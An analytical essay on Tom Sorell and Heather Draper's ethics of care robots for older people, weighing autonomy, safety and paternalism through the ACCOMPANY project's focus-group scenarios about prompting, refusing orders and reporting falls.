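# Tom Sorell on autonomy, safety and paternalism in care robots for older people

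## Why should a care robot let an older person take risks?

Tom Sorell, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, and the bioethicist Heather Draper have argued that a robot looking after a mentally competent older person should normally do what that person wants, even when it is risky. They set out this view mainly in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014). The paper is about care robots, or "carebots", which stay in someone's home to help, prompt or monitor them, or to keep them company.

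The article grew out of ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted a robot called the Care-O-bot as a companion for older people living alone. Sorell and Draper worked on the project from October 2011 to September 2014, with Draper as principal investigator. The Care-O-bot moves around the home, has an arm for fetching and carrying, and communicates through a tablet. It can remind its user of a doctor's appointment, learn that the user gets up at nine rather than seven, and detect a fall. It can also distinguish its user from visitors and give the user's orders more weight.

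Sorell and Draper's argument concerns older people who are physically frail and isolated but have near-complete cognitive functioning. It does not cover people with dementia, and the robot may not suit the very oldest users either. This restriction matters because some later critics write about people the argument does not cover.

### Capacity and paternalism

Capacity is the mental ability to make a given decision for oneself. Ethicists call people competent if they meet the legal standard for capacity, which lets them decide about their own welfare, enter into contracts and make wills. Competence does not require good judgement, so a competent person can ignore sound advice and regret it.

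*Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's classic definition of paternalism as interference with a person's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. Hiding a man's cigarettes is paternalistic if the aim is to protect his lungs, but not if it is to protect the curtains. Paternalism is not always wrong, and Liedo gives the example of a parent who makes a reluctant child wear a bicycle helmet.

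The helmet is easy to defend because the child cannot yet weigh the risk. With an adult, whether interference is justified depends on whether it overrides a competent choice or makes up for a missing ability to choose. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) draws much the same distinction between "negative autonomy", which is freedom from outside interference, even when well meant, and "incapacitated autonomy", where a person lacks the abilities needed to make a sound decision. When a robot keeps a man's door shut at three in the morning, an observer may be unable to tell whether he is confused and being protected or lucid and being imprisoned.

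Sorell and Draper object to overriding competent people's choices, but not to helping someone who cannot decide. If a bath overflows, for instance, they are happy for the robot to shut off the water and ask the user what to do next. Asking an outsider instead would undermine the user's autonomy, unless the user was incapacitated.

### The argument from equal treatment

When a middle-aged man's family dislikes his new partner, hardly anyone would think his daughter gets to decide whom he sees, even if he depends on her for meals and laundry. Sorell and Draper start from ordinary judgements like this. They argue that an older man should have less freedom than this only if something about being older makes him less able to lead his own life.

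They argue that neither declining mobility nor worsening memory justifies treating older people differently from other adults. Plenty of younger people are forgetful, and some lose their mobility in accidents, yet nobody concludes that they cannot make decisions. A forgetful younger person may decide no better than a forgetful older one. So unless an older person has a cognitive impairment, there is every reason to treat them like any other adult, with the right to make their own mistakes and take the consequences.

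Sorell put the point more sharply in *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics supplemented for 21st century care robots*, a press release that his university issued in August 2014. He argued that denying older people the choices open to everyone else would leave them with "an arbitrarily worse moral status". He added that there is reason to treat autonomy as "overriding" when values conflict. As the word "arbitrarily" indicates, he objects to treating people differently solely because of their age, so he can still accept that people with and without capacity call for different treatment.

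This is a good argument against inferring from someone's physical frailty that their mind is weak too. Liedo describes a well-meaning version of that habit as "masked ageism", in which people who want to help assume that everyone past a certain age needs protecting. But the argument is comparative, which limits what it can prove. It implies that older people should have the same latitude as younger adults, but not how much latitude either should have, so someone who favoured stricter protection for adults of all ages could accept every step. Frailty can also make the results of a decision much worse without affecting the ability to decide, so a fair comparison between two people has to consider that the same activity may be riskier for one of them.

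### Six values and their order

A designer needs more than a general defence of choice, so Sorell and Draper list six values that a robot for frail and isolated older people should promote:

- autonomy: being able to set goals in life and choose the means to them
- independence: being able to carry out one's goals without the permission, help or material resources of others
- enablement: having the means of realising one's goals and choices, or having access to them
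- safety: being able readily to avoid pain or harm
- privacy: being able to pursue one's goals and act on one's choices without being watched
- social connectedness: keeping up regularly with friends and family, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to

All six are in the background of most able-bodied adults' lives. Sorell and Draper want to preserve them in old age, with technology making up for some of the isolation and physical decline.

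Autonomy means making one's own choices, while independence means being able to carry them out without relying on others. Sorell and Draper give the example of a man who chooses to live as a sailor but can only do so if a shipping company hires him. He is autonomous because the choice is entirely his own, but he would be an independent sailor only if he had a suitable boat for as long as he wanted that life. Similarly, an older woman who decides to spend the afternoon in her garden, but needs help getting down the step, is autonomous without being independent. A care robot can help her because what she lacks is strength, but it couldn't make up for a lack of money.

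Because the values on such a list can conflict, Sorell and Draper give priority to autonomy, which they call the "organizing value". (Older people and carers in three countries later discussed the ranking in focus groups.) Autonomy also shapes how they understand the other values. Privacy is valuable partly because being alone lets people find out what they can and cannot still do, and plan around it. Social connectedness counts when the user has chosen the company; otherwise, they remark, it may only empower busybodies. Enablement is harder to reconcile with autonomy, since regaining an ability can take exercises that the person would rather skip.

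### Where safety wins

Sorell and Draper accept that safety can outweigh autonomy when respecting a choice would threaten the user's life or physical well-being. They do not think this makes safety the supreme value, because many safety risks do not cause major injury even when they materialize. Autonomy may take priority when the worst result is minor harm, or harm that is worse than minor but "tolerable and survivable".

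Sorell and Draper give the example of a person who would rather have bruises for a week than stay seated or use a walking frame. Middle-aged people can make that kind of choice without asking anyone, so the robot should not interfere with an older person's decision to get up and be active. The user might be able to switch off the robot's prompts about the walking frame, and perhaps switch them on again later. A practical advantage of the switch, which Sorell and Draper do not mention, is that the user can decide once, at a calm moment, and the robot does not have to assess her judgement each time she stands up.

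The example is unrealistic because the bruises are certain. Real people who get up without a walker usually come to no harm, sometimes bruise themselves, and occasionally break a hip. If the robot goes by the worst possible outcome, almost any unaided step by a very frail person counts as too risky to allow, but if it goes by the most likely outcome, some very dangerous habits count as harmless. Sorell and Draper give no rule for combining how bad a harm is with how likely it is.

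Sorell's public statement does take likelihood into account. *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics supplemented for 21st century care robots* reports three possible exceptions to the priority of autonomy: people who lack capacity, people who are highly dependent, and cases where living in one's own way is "highly likely to lead to the need for rescue". But a person can need rescue without suffering major harm, as when a woman slides unhurt to the floor and cannot get up. Taken literally, the exception could cover many frail people who live alone, the very people the argument was meant for. It is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 article, where Sorell and Draper suggest that a competent user may decide for herself whether a mishap counts as an emergency.

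Sorell and Draper accept that a fall that counts as minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they insist that the threshold still has to be "quite high", because too cautious a safety regime could undermine an older person's autonomy entirely. This greater vulnerability complicates the idea of equal treatment. If equality means tolerating the same amount of injury at every age, the 90-year-old is allowed to do far less than the 45-year-old, because more of what she does could injure her badly. If it means letting her do the same things, the robot has to let her risk much worse injuries.

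Setting a high threshold is a compromise between autonomy and safety, and it is motivated by a wish to protect autonomy, not by any fact about injuries. The threshold therefore cannot serve as an independent test of when autonomy should give way, and it does not give engineers a number to use. "Tolerable" could mean tolerable to the person concerned, which fits the bruises well, since they are acceptable because of her own preference. But users would then set the threshold themselves, and the robot would have no grounds for refusing someone who is willing to die.

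### The balcony

That last possibility comes up in a case that Sorell and Draper take from Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write on the ethics of robot care. A user tells a lifting robot to release him over the side of a high balcony. Sorell and Draper say that designers would have good reason to program the robot not to comply, because it would not normally be able to determine whether the request was competent, with no treatable depression behind it.

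But the robot also cannot tell whether a request to put away the walking frame is competent. If ignorance alone justified refusal, the robot could refuse almost any risky request, and autonomy would no longer have priority in practice. Its ignorance justifies refusal only in combination with the harm a wrong guess would do. Obeying a confused request about the frame may cause a bruise, while refusing a competent one treats an adult like a child. On the balcony, wrongly treating a request as competent would kill someone who may not have meant it.

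Care workers reason similarly. In *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities*, a qualitative study of nursing assistants, one participant wondered whether a robot would understand a man who wants to stand up but says "sit down". Another thought that a wrong instruction might not matter much in a small task, such as fetching something, but could have unimaginable consequences in a serious one.

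Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, describes a "sliding scale" from medical ethics, on which a riskier medical intervention requires a greater capacity to decide. A robot using this scale could presume that a person is competent to decide about the walking frame, but nothing it could observe would show enough capacity for the decision about the balcony. This preserves both of Sorell and Draper's verdicts, but it means that a person's choices are doubted most when she has the most at stake, as when she decides to go on living alone after several bad falls.

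Sorell and Draper do not use another difference between the two cases. The person with the bruises wants the robot to keep out of her way, whereas the man on the balcony wants it to kill him. A human carer could refuse to take part in a death without judging the man's competence. That would be a stronger reason for the robot to refuse too, because it would still hold if machines became good at judging competence. It would not settle the cases Sorell and Draper mention in which a robot helps a user to eat, drink or smoke too much. There the robot does take part, but the harm is slow and nobody seriously doubts that the user can decide. Sorell and Draper compare such cases to familiar disputes in public health and leave them open.

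In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 248 publications on robots in the care of older people, drawn from a search in early 2023. The questions they list as unsettled include whether, and when, a robot may act without consent to protect someone.

### Who shapes the choices?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, concedes more to the argument than most critics do. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), he calls the hope that robots might enhance older people's autonomy the most plausible argument for developing them, and cites Sorell and Draper for it. He then gives three reasons for thinking the argument is weaker than it looks.

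His first reason is that people need recognition, meaning social relations that acknowledge them as particular individuals and valued members of a community. Machines cannot provide this, so even people who freely choose robot care lose something, and they can be worse off as a result. His next reason is that a society that spends its money on robots rather than on care workers' wages may leave older people to choose between a robot and no help at all. They will pick the robot and, since people adapt to their circumstances, most will probably be content with it.

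Sorell's last and most fundamental reason is that designers help to shape what users want, because tools make some actions easy and hide others. Designers of care robots have unusually large influence, because they have to decide which daily activities and goals matter. They tend to be engineers at elite universities, officials and wealthy corporations, while the users are socially isolated older people.

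Sorell and Draper had anticipated part of this. They wrote that when a robot conflicts with what older people say they want, its engineers may think they know better or may not have bothered to find out. ACCOMPANY consulted panels of older people in the UK, the Netherlands and France. The panels cared about mobility, self-care and isolation, but seemed not to care much about "co-learning", the process by which user and robot adapt to each other. Sorell and Draper thought co-learning might still bring other benefits, so they did not conclude that the project should drop it. They also thought a feature that older people do not much want can have a therapeutic rationale, so long as designers have listened to them overall. Sparrow could cite this as an example of older people giving their opinion while designers keep the final say.

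Even so, Sparrow's objection is mainly about whether robots should be in the home and who should design them. Sorell and Draper partly agree with him on the first point, since they suspect that cheaper and simpler devices would usually do better than a Care-O-bot. Once a robot is in the home, his objection doesn't support letting it overrule its user, because that would replace still more of her preferences with the designers'. He does show that a robot can carry out every order and still leave its user with less say over her life than the word "autonomy" suggests.

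### Does autonomy depend on other people?

A second criticism holds that autonomy is relational: the abilities that make it up, such as understanding one's situation and trusting one's own judgement, develop or decline with a person's relationships and surroundings. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) expected robots to increase independence, but also feared that heavy reliance on them would create a new dependency, weaken human contact and so undermine autonomy. *Care ethics and the transformation of care* adds that a social robot imitates a carer's responsiveness without being vulnerable, since nothing the other person does can hurt it or affect it emotionally. If that is right, a robot that obeys an older person who has no human company does not do enough for that person's autonomy.

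Sorell and Draper consider the related complaint that their framework is "too individualistic" because it ignores how much older people depend on carers. On this view, a person's freedom to take risks should perhaps shrink as others give up more of their own choices to look after her. Sorell and Draper are not persuaded that autonomous older people necessarily overburden carers. They add that ACCOMPANY's users have only moderate disabilities, so the trade-off between autonomy and high dependence does not arise. They also argue that, in general, the burden of proof lies with the carer. This is a fair reply for the people the project had in mind, but users grow frailer, and it offers little guidance once one of them becomes highly dependent.

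Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues for a relational view of autonomy that allows a good deal of interference. Kropf considers the worry that a robot might disregard someone's autonomy to stop them falling from a chair, and answers that both humans and robots may step in, and that doing so even strengthens relational autonomy. But Kropf is writing about people in the early stages of dementia, whose ability to decide may already be in doubt. The claim would be hard to accept for competent people, because if every protective intervention counted as strengthening autonomy, we could no longer use the word to recognize when a person has been overruled. Kropf also groups Sorell and Draper with authors who mostly assess pet-like robots, although their article is built around the Care-O-bot.

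Liedo also starts from relational autonomy but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that such robots should never act paternalistically on their own towards competent older adults. People find it easier to trust their own judgement when others trust it, and paternalistic treatment can teach them helplessness. Relatives and professionals are also usually available to handle a hard conflict between a user's wishes and her health, so nobody needs to delegate it to a robot.

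Liedo also draws on the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho, who argues in *Moral difference between humans and robots* that some paternalistic acts are permissible for humans but not for robots, because humans can have a kind of reason for acting that robots lack. As Liedo explains it, such acts require the right sort of relationship. A parent may forbid a child sweets, but a stranger may not. Similarly, a relative might have some standing to keep salt away from a patient who should avoid it, while a robot has none. Ho's argument counts against one of Sorell and Draper's supporting remarks, that a robot which halts an activity when its user falls is only doing what one would expect of a human helper who respected autonomy. It also gives the user more protection from the robot than Sorell and Draper had claimed for her.

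Liedo allows a robot to take part in paternalism only when humans supervise it and their own conduct is acceptable. A daughter could then use the robot to refuse her mother salt, which the robot may not do by itself. Her mother would hear the same voice either way and might not be able to tell the difference.

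## May a robot nag or refuse orders for the user's own good?

After ranking their six values on philosophical grounds, Sorell and Draper wanted to know whether people who might live or work with a care robot would rank them the same way. With their ACCOMPANY partners, they held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, and they published the main results in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016). Nine groups consisted of older people, six of informal carers (mostly relatives) and six of formal carers such as nurses and care workers. Local facilitators led the discussions in the participants' own languages, using a shared list of questions.

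Each group discussed four invented people who live with a Care-O-bot. Marie is reluctant to walk, Frank does not want to join an online fishing forum, Nina is rude, and Louis does not want his family to hear about his falls. The participants had not seen the list of values. Draper and Sorell then independently labelled passages in 12 of the transcripts by theme, looking for the six values and anything new. The French and Dutch facilitators labelled the other nine once everyone had agreed on the themes.

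The participants recognised all six values and proposed no others. This is limited support for the list, because Draper and Sorell wrote the scenarios to bring those values into conflict and looked for them when coding the data. They admit that the scenarios "almost certainly" biased the results. They also decline to count opinions or generalise from them, so the study cannot be used to estimate what percentage of older people would accept any given robot behaviour.

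In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, Bedaf, Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2016) analysed the discussions of Marie in more detail. They list one fewer formal carer than Draper and Sorell, so they count 122 participants instead of 123. Some groups had a dominant speaker, 79% of the participants were women, and most of the older people outside Birmingham already knew the project. Bedaf and colleagues still think the participants can represent the general population. This is hard to accept, because the participants were volunteers who came largely through care organisations and personal contacts.

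### Marie and the glass of water

Marie is 78 and has lived alone since her husband died ten years ago. She needs to move about because she has leg ulcers, so several times a day the robot suggests that they go to the window and look at the garden or the street. She ignores it, because walking is uncomfortable and she is afraid of falling. The robot also brings her bottled water, although her nurse would like her to walk to the kitchen with it and let it carry the drink back. She is grateful for its reminders to take her antibiotics. Its reminders to put her leg up irritate her, since she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first.

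The facilitators also raised a possibility that is not in the story: the robot could refuse to fetch a drink unless Marie came too.

Participants in all three types of group found reminders useful, especially for medicines, as long as the robot did not give them too often or at a bad moment. A Dutch participant imagined it standing by the chair every half hour during a thrilling film. A British carer suggested a gentle reminder after 40 minutes, unlike a car's seatbelt alarm. Draper, Sorell and colleagues suggest in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that people accept reminders because they help them carry out plans they already have. That explanation fits Marie's antibiotics but not the walk to the window, which she has no plan to take.

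Prompts to do something healthy divided the groups. One older participant, who had spent four months in a chair, thought the robot should be more forthright, because it is hard to get up when you know it will hurt. Another pointed out that the robot couldn't know whether Marie's leg was worse that day or whether she had a hangover. Informal carers doubted that a robot would move a stubborn parent, and some found the attempt patronising. Formal carers expected that forcing people to exercise would only make them resent it. Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014) note in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* that this objection may mean formal carers would accept force if it worked.

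Most older participants said that the user should always stay in control, and several said that the robot should not override her even if she makes a bad decision. Some formal carers disagreed where safety was at stake. But participants worried that withholding drinks could cause dehydration. Older people in Birmingham thought Marie might go without a drink, and an informal carer in Hertfordshire said she might be incapacitated. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that the robot would eventually have to fetch the drink.

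This objection does not show that participants put autonomy first, because dehydration is a safety concern, and so autonomy and safety both favour bringing Marie the water. A better test would be an order for something she could do without. On that point, one informal carer took the opposite view and would not have programmed the robot to bring her treats at all.

### Obeying her now or keeping her able

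Bedaf and colleagues use the term "care gap" for the difference between what a person can still do and what living independently requires. A robot that fetches everything fills this gap at first but may later widen it as the user loses abilities she no longer practises. French formal carers knew this pattern from clients who think that because they have paid for help, the carer should do the job instead of them. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* raises a similar worry about nursing-home residents who rely on a robot for tasks as simple as turning on a light.

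If Marie can no longer reach her kitchen, she may have to leave her home, and she would then lose many other choices. So a robot that always obeys her may protect her autonomy today but reduce it in two years' time. Bedaf and colleagues report that participants still tended to favour obedience. They list independence as a topic that came up only in the carers' groups, but they also write that every group discussed this conflict. If the list is right, the older participants may have preferred an obedient robot without considering that it could leave them less independent.

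Sorell and Draper were less committed to obedience in 2014 than their ranking of values suggests. They wrote that a robot would not necessarily work against a user's autonomy if it refused to do things she could reasonably do for herself, or things "which it might be good for her to do for herself". The first ground is plausible. A man who tells his wife to make her own tea does not override her autonomy, since she is free to make it or go without. The second ground is paternalistic, and it could justify making Marie walk for every drink however much it hurt. Marie also depends on the robot far more than most people depend on a spouse for tea, so even refusing to do what she could reasonably do for herself puts real pressure on her.

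Sorell and Draper compare the robot to a physiotherapist. After a stroke or an amputation, patients often have to repeat uncomfortable movements, and physiotherapists coax, persuade and sometimes coerce them into doing so. The aim is greater independence, which is compatible with autonomy, but Sorell and Draper are less sure that a robot may use coercion to achieve it. They suggest that this may depend on what the user agreed to when the robot arrived.

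Comparing the robot to a physiotherapist also gives reasons to protect Marie. A physiotherapist can see that she is in pain and leaves at the end of the session, while the robot is there all day. Draper and Sorell add that some rehabilitation machines move a patient's limbs, and the patient can stop using the machine if it hurts too much. They ask whether a care robot's user should have similar control. If so, the robot may urge Marie to walk, but she can call off the exercise.

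### Servant, companion or nurse?

Participants often judged what the robot should do by the kind of helper they took it to be. If it is a servant, it should bring the water, but if it is more like a nurse, there may be reasons for it to refuse, since health professionals do not have to provide whatever a patient asks for.

Sorell and Draper had already likened the robot to the paid companion of late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century England, who lived with an employer, usually a single woman, and deferred to her wishes, though it was unseemly to treat the companion roughly. They do not think the Care-O-bot is quite a servant, because it is there for tasks that users are unable, rather than unwilling, to do. This distinction counts against Marie, who apparently can walk to the kitchen. Nurses and other carers have their own ideas about how much help to give, and an "enabler" may even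 seem superior to the person being enabled.

But one robot can fill all these roles, and participants switched between them from case to case. People can pick the label that suits the view they already hold, calling the robot a servant if they think Marie should have her water and a nurse if they don't, so the label adds little to the argument. Draper and colleagues suggest that developers give each robot a clearly defined role, which may mean using several simple robots instead of one complicated one. Marie could then ignore the exercise coach and still get a drink from the robot that fetches things. This would spare her the pressure, but the coach would lose its only way of making her get up.

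### The prior agreement

Many participants assumed that Marie had agreed to have the robot and that this gave her some duty to cooperate. One older Dutch participant said, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house." Some informal carers thought that if she ignored the robot, the provider could give it to someone else.

Draper and Sorell turn this idea into a procedure. Before installing a robot, a council or health authority should explain what the robot can do, ask the older person which functions would be useful, and tell her how she can refuse or stop cooperating. Ideally this happens face to face. She then has a trial period with the robot, and perhaps a period without it so that she knows what she would be giving up. If she later stops cooperating beyond a certain point, the provider interviews her about removing it. She can look at the evidence and decide to cooperate,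 reconsider whether living independently suits her, or point out a fault in the agreement.

Draper and Sorell also suggest that the user might get the options to refuse only after the trial, so that she discovers how useful the robot can be. She would then have the least control while the robot is still new to her. The provider could just as well ask her to give every function a fair try, while letting her stop any of them from the first day.

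#### If she changes her mind

Marie's agreement in March does not obviously settle what the robot may do in June, when her leg hurts and she wants a drink. Draper and colleagues accept that people can withdraw their consent in healthcare, so neither the robot nor anyone else should compel her to cooperate. But the provider may take the robot away. They compare this to accepting a car on condition that you give the neighbours lifts. On this view, Marie's earlier promise can justify ending the arrangement but not keeping water from her.

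Participants in the 2025 study *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* also wanted the user to have the final say. A 69-year-old man said the robot should stop immediately when told to, and only then ask whether to change the routine or give up.

Some people do want help sticking to a resolution. The participant who had spent four months in a chair might well ask a robot to be stubborn. The robot could then urge her once more to keep to her plan before fetching the drink, so she would wait a minute or two but wouldn't go thirsty.

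Draper and colleagues point out another drawback of taking the robot away. If the provider takes it back once the user has recovered, as a hospital does with crutches, a user who likes having it around has a reason to recover slowly.

#### If the alternative is a care home

One older participant in Hertfordshire assumed that nobody had told Marie she must either take the robot or go into care. An informal carer there proposed almost the same choice, suggesting that users sign an agreement to have the robot "instead of going into a care home". The comparison with the car fails in that case, because Marie would lose her home if she refused the robot, while someone who turns down the car is no worse off than before.

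Consent can be valid even when the alternative is bad, as when people freely agree to surgery that will save their lives. But a council that controls both the robot and the care-home place can attach conditions that Marie would never accept if she had anywhere else to go. Draper and colleagues say that the robot's goals must be reasonable and that she must understand them in advance. The first requirement matters more, because a desperate person can fully understand a harsh condition and still agree to it. The review by Leineweber and colleagues includes the worry that families, too, may force a robot on a competent person to save themselves time and work.

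#### If she cannot foresee the robot's influence

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Isn't Power*, doubt that information is enough for informed consent to a social robot. They argue that people respond to its face, voice and movements as they would to a living thing, even when they know it is a machine. In one experiment they describe, researchers told participants they could leave a tedious task at any time. When participants tried to leave, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Marie could not learn from a list of functions how hard such a robot is to refuse.

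Berzuk and colleagues concede that researchers often stage such experiments to exaggerate the effect. People may also find it easier to ignore a robot they have lived with for months than one they have just encountered in a laboratory. Older participants in the focus groups found Marie's disobedience believable, and one said they didn't always do as they were told either.

A trial period partly meets the objection, because Marie would feel the robot's influence before committing herself. But she might also become attached to it, which would make the threat of losing it more powerful. Draper and Sorell's procedure includes an interview only if she stops cooperating, so if the robot wears her down and she keeps cooperating, nobody asks whether she still wants to. A review at fixed intervals would catch this.

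### Persuasion and persistence

Draper and Sorell see a danger in a robot's ability to work ten hours a day without minding, which a French informal carer considered an advantage. A human carer who keeps asking eventually gets tired, but a robot can go on until the user gives in, and Draper and Sorell regard that as coercion. They would rather have a persuasive robot than a persistent one. On their view, persuading someone means giving her reasons, and if she accepts them, the decision is still her own. A persuasive robot would explain to Marie why walking helps her ulcers, ask what puts her off, and take the answer seriously.

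Participants doubted that a robot could do this, and many expected a human to do the persuading. Some of what they counted as persuasion was less respectful. One older French participant suggested that Frank's family could pretend to press the wrong button, so that he came across the fishing forum as if by accident. Draper and colleagues call this "autonomy promoting paternalism", meaning limited pressure, for a limited time, that lets a person experience an option and still turn it down. But the trick gives Frank no reasons, so participants' enthusiasm for persuasion only partly supports the reason-giving kind that Draper and Sorell recommend.

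Draper and Sorell also object to a gentler method. When a user resisted a prompt, their own project, ACCOMPANY, tended to have the robot or a carer offer to do the activity with her. They think that "let's do it together" can treat an adult like a child, because it assumes that she is stubborn or timid and ignores her reasons. If a woman avoids the park because she is afraid of tripping, offering her an arm addresses her reason, but company would not help if she simply dislikes walking in the rain.

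Marie has both kinds of reason. A robot that steadied her would help with her fear of falling, but its company would not ease her discomfort. Draper and Sorell go further and say that a robot's offers to do things together might always be patronising, because it cannot appreciate the point of the activity. That seems too strong, since a walking stick doesn't appreciate the point of a walk either, and nobody finds it patronising. The robot can offer support as long as it does not give the impression of sharing the effort.

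### Coaching robots at home

Some older people now live with robots that do part of what Marie's does. An Associated Press story, *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), describes Brian and Brenda Marquis of New Hampshire. Their robot rolls into the living room several times a day and asks, "Do you want to exercise now?" It also gives medication reminders and guides Brian's exercises as he recovers from a brain injury. The exercise prompt is a question, so he can say no without defying an order.

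In *A robot in the living room*, Zafrani, Nimrod and Edan (2026) gave nine people aged 85 to 97 a robot for physical and cognitive training and interviewed them over three months. Some made it part of their daily routine and others used it only now and then, but in both groups it strengthened their image of themselves as active and healthy. This is encouraging for a robot that people are free to ignore, although nine people are too few to show how common either pattern would be.

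In *Examining Engagement and Motivation in a Conversational Robotic Exercise Coach* (Hata, 2026), ten people aged 59 and over exercised with a conversational robot. Those with low motivation still rated the sessions highly, which suggests that enjoyable company might achieve some of what nagging is meant to achieve. But Hata used the "Wizard-of-Oz" method, in which a person secretly controls part of the robot's behavior, so the result does not show that a robot can be good company by itself.

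*Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, also reports a preference for reminders over other kinds of initiative. Participants welcomed unprompted help with routine tasks such as taking medicine, or when their hands were full, but otherwise wanted the system to wait for a request. Larger questions about health remain open, and in October 2026 UTMB (2026), a university medical centre in Texas, was still recruiting older people to try ElliQ, a companion robot that gives reminders and asks how they are.

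Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, tested a robot that led daily cognitive stimulation sessions for nine people with dementia, whom Sorell and Draper's argument does not cover. Over one week at home, participants completed nearly half the sessions, more than is typical when carers lead them. Relatives often helped start the sessions, so the robot had not taken over the persuading that the focus groups thought only people could do.

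## May a robot report a fall or a missed pill against the user's wishes?

A robot that prompts people to walk or take their pills can also record whether they did so. Marie tells her nurse that she is moving around more, but the robot's data would show that she ignores its prompts. In 2014 Sorell and Draper held that a care robot should not normally share information about its user with outsiders, or let anyone into the home, without the user's permission, partly because people need privacy to find out what they can still do.

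They did allow the robot to act on what it detects, as with the overflowing bath, so long as the user decides what happens next. Falls are harder because the user may be unconscious and unable to decide.

### Who decides what counts as an emergency?

Sorell and Draper had faced this problem in their work on telecare, the alarms and sensors that call for outside help. In some telecare systems, staff at a monitoring centre decide when to intervene. Sorell and Draper asked why competent people should not decide this themselves, as users of wearable alarms have long done. A smoke or flood sensor can warn the resident, who sets off her own alarm if she cannot cope. Even a fall need not be an emergency if she can cope with it. They suggested the same arrangement for medicines, in which a sensor alerts her to a missed dose and she decides whether to take it.

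They also cite surveys in which telecare users disliked losing control over who learns of their increasing frailty. In *Telecare, remote monitoring and care*, Draper and Sorell (2013) warned of "function-creep", in which monitoring can send more and more information to carers and eventually undermine independence. For instance, a family might install a sensor to get help quickly, then later use its data as evidence that their father should not live alone.

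Sorell and Draper did not regard telecare as sinister. Unlike state surveillance, it is meant to benefit the person it monitors, who has normally consented to it. *Telecare, surveillance, and the welfare state* (2012) argues that the main objection to telecare is that it risks deepening users' isolation, not that it is intrusive.

Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* argues that an older person can rationally refuse a life of heavy monitoring because she prefers the after-effects of a fall. But few people have to choose between the two, since an alarm can reveal very little. *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence*, a 2025 review, counts getting help when needed as one meaning of independence, alongside self-reliance and a sense of control. On that view, an alarm can make someone more independent, at least if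 she wants it.

The 2014 rule was not absolute either. Sorell and Draper accepted that a robot should sometimes report a fall to a carer or medical centre even if the user objects, but they did not say when.

### Louis's falls

Louis, the last of the four invented people discussed in the focus groups, is 75 and determined to stay in his own home. An accident in his forties left him with a weak leg, and he now falls about once a week. He usually gets up with the robot's help, but recently he lay in the cold for several hours, unable to reach the toilet, and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who already bring him food, clean and do his laundry, took turns staying with him while he recovered. They want the robot to alert them as soon as he falls, but Louis does not want them rushing round every time.

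Draper and Sorell report that the predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should summon help after a fall, even against the user's wishes. Most participants would first give the user time to get up. He could choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and perhaps whom it called, but he could not tell it to call nobody. A Dutch formal carer proposed an alarm if the user stayed in the same spot for ten minutes.

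To see why the delay matters, suppose Louis falls 52 times in a year (the numbers are invented). He gets up within ten minutes 48 times, takes longer but manages three times, and once cannot get up at all.

| Design | Alerts in a year | Needless alerts | The fall he cannot get up from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at every fall | 52 | 51 | His family hears at once |
| Alarm that only Louis can trigger | 0 or 1 | 0 | His family hears only if he can and does call |
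| Alert after ten minutes on the floor | 4 | 3 | His family hears after ten minutes |

The alarm his daughters-in-law want would send them on a needless trip almost every week, and they might start ignoring it. An alarm that only Louis can trigger fails if he is unconscious or too proud to use it. The ten-minute alarm would have spared him those hours in the cold and kept 48 of his falls private. If he were usually slow to get up, it would go off far more often, and he would need a longer delay.

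#### If he refuses help

The robot could also ask Louis after ten minutes whether he wants help. If he does not answer, calling someone fits the 2014 framework, which lets the robot contact outsiders when the user is incapacitated. Raising the alarm overrides his wishes only if he is awake, understands the question and says no.

Participants found it incongruous that a robot carer could be present and do nothing. But a human carer can accept a refusal of help and still bring a blanket and a drink, then ask again in half an hour, and a robot with an arm might do much the same. As time passes, cold and pain make injury more likely and may cloud the judgement of a user who has fallen. Raising the alarm after two hours of refusals is therefore easier to defend than raising it after ten minutes. Participants spoke only vaguely about when the user would come to harm without help.

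### How far Draper and Sorell moved

Draper and Sorell largely followed the groups' views. In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (2014), their final report on the ethics for ACCOMPANY, they wrote that the robot should raise an alarm when the threat to safety is significant, and that the user could not override this final threshold. Their 2016 paper keeps the alarm as a default, in line with participants' views, but no longer explicitly states that the user cannot override it. They also write that the user and provider could agree in advance on what counts as a genuine emergency. It is unclear whether Louis could then negotiate a threshold so high that the alarm hardly ever went off.

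They concluded that their values needed putting into practice more than revising, though safety might matter more than they had supposed. Their ranking of those values has changed little, because in 2014 they already put safety first when the danger was serious. Who applies the ranking has changed more. In 2014 a competent user could decide for herself whether a fall was an emergency. On the later view, beyond a certain point, the robot's settings determine this instead. That concedes a lot to Louis's family, since his whole complaint is about losing that decision.

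The focus groups give it only modest support. If most older people would want such an alarm, that is a good reason to deliver the robot with the alarm switched on, but it does not justify imposing the alarm on the few who would switch it off.

Draper and Sorell propose a better test: whether one could justify the same restriction to an autonomous middle-aged adult. If Louis had been falling every week at 45, soon after his accident, his family would surely have urged him to get an alarm, but few people would have let them install one that he could not turn off. A long time on the floor is more dangerous at 75, which supports a shorter delay, but removing the off switch needs a further argument.

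### Missed pills and honest answers

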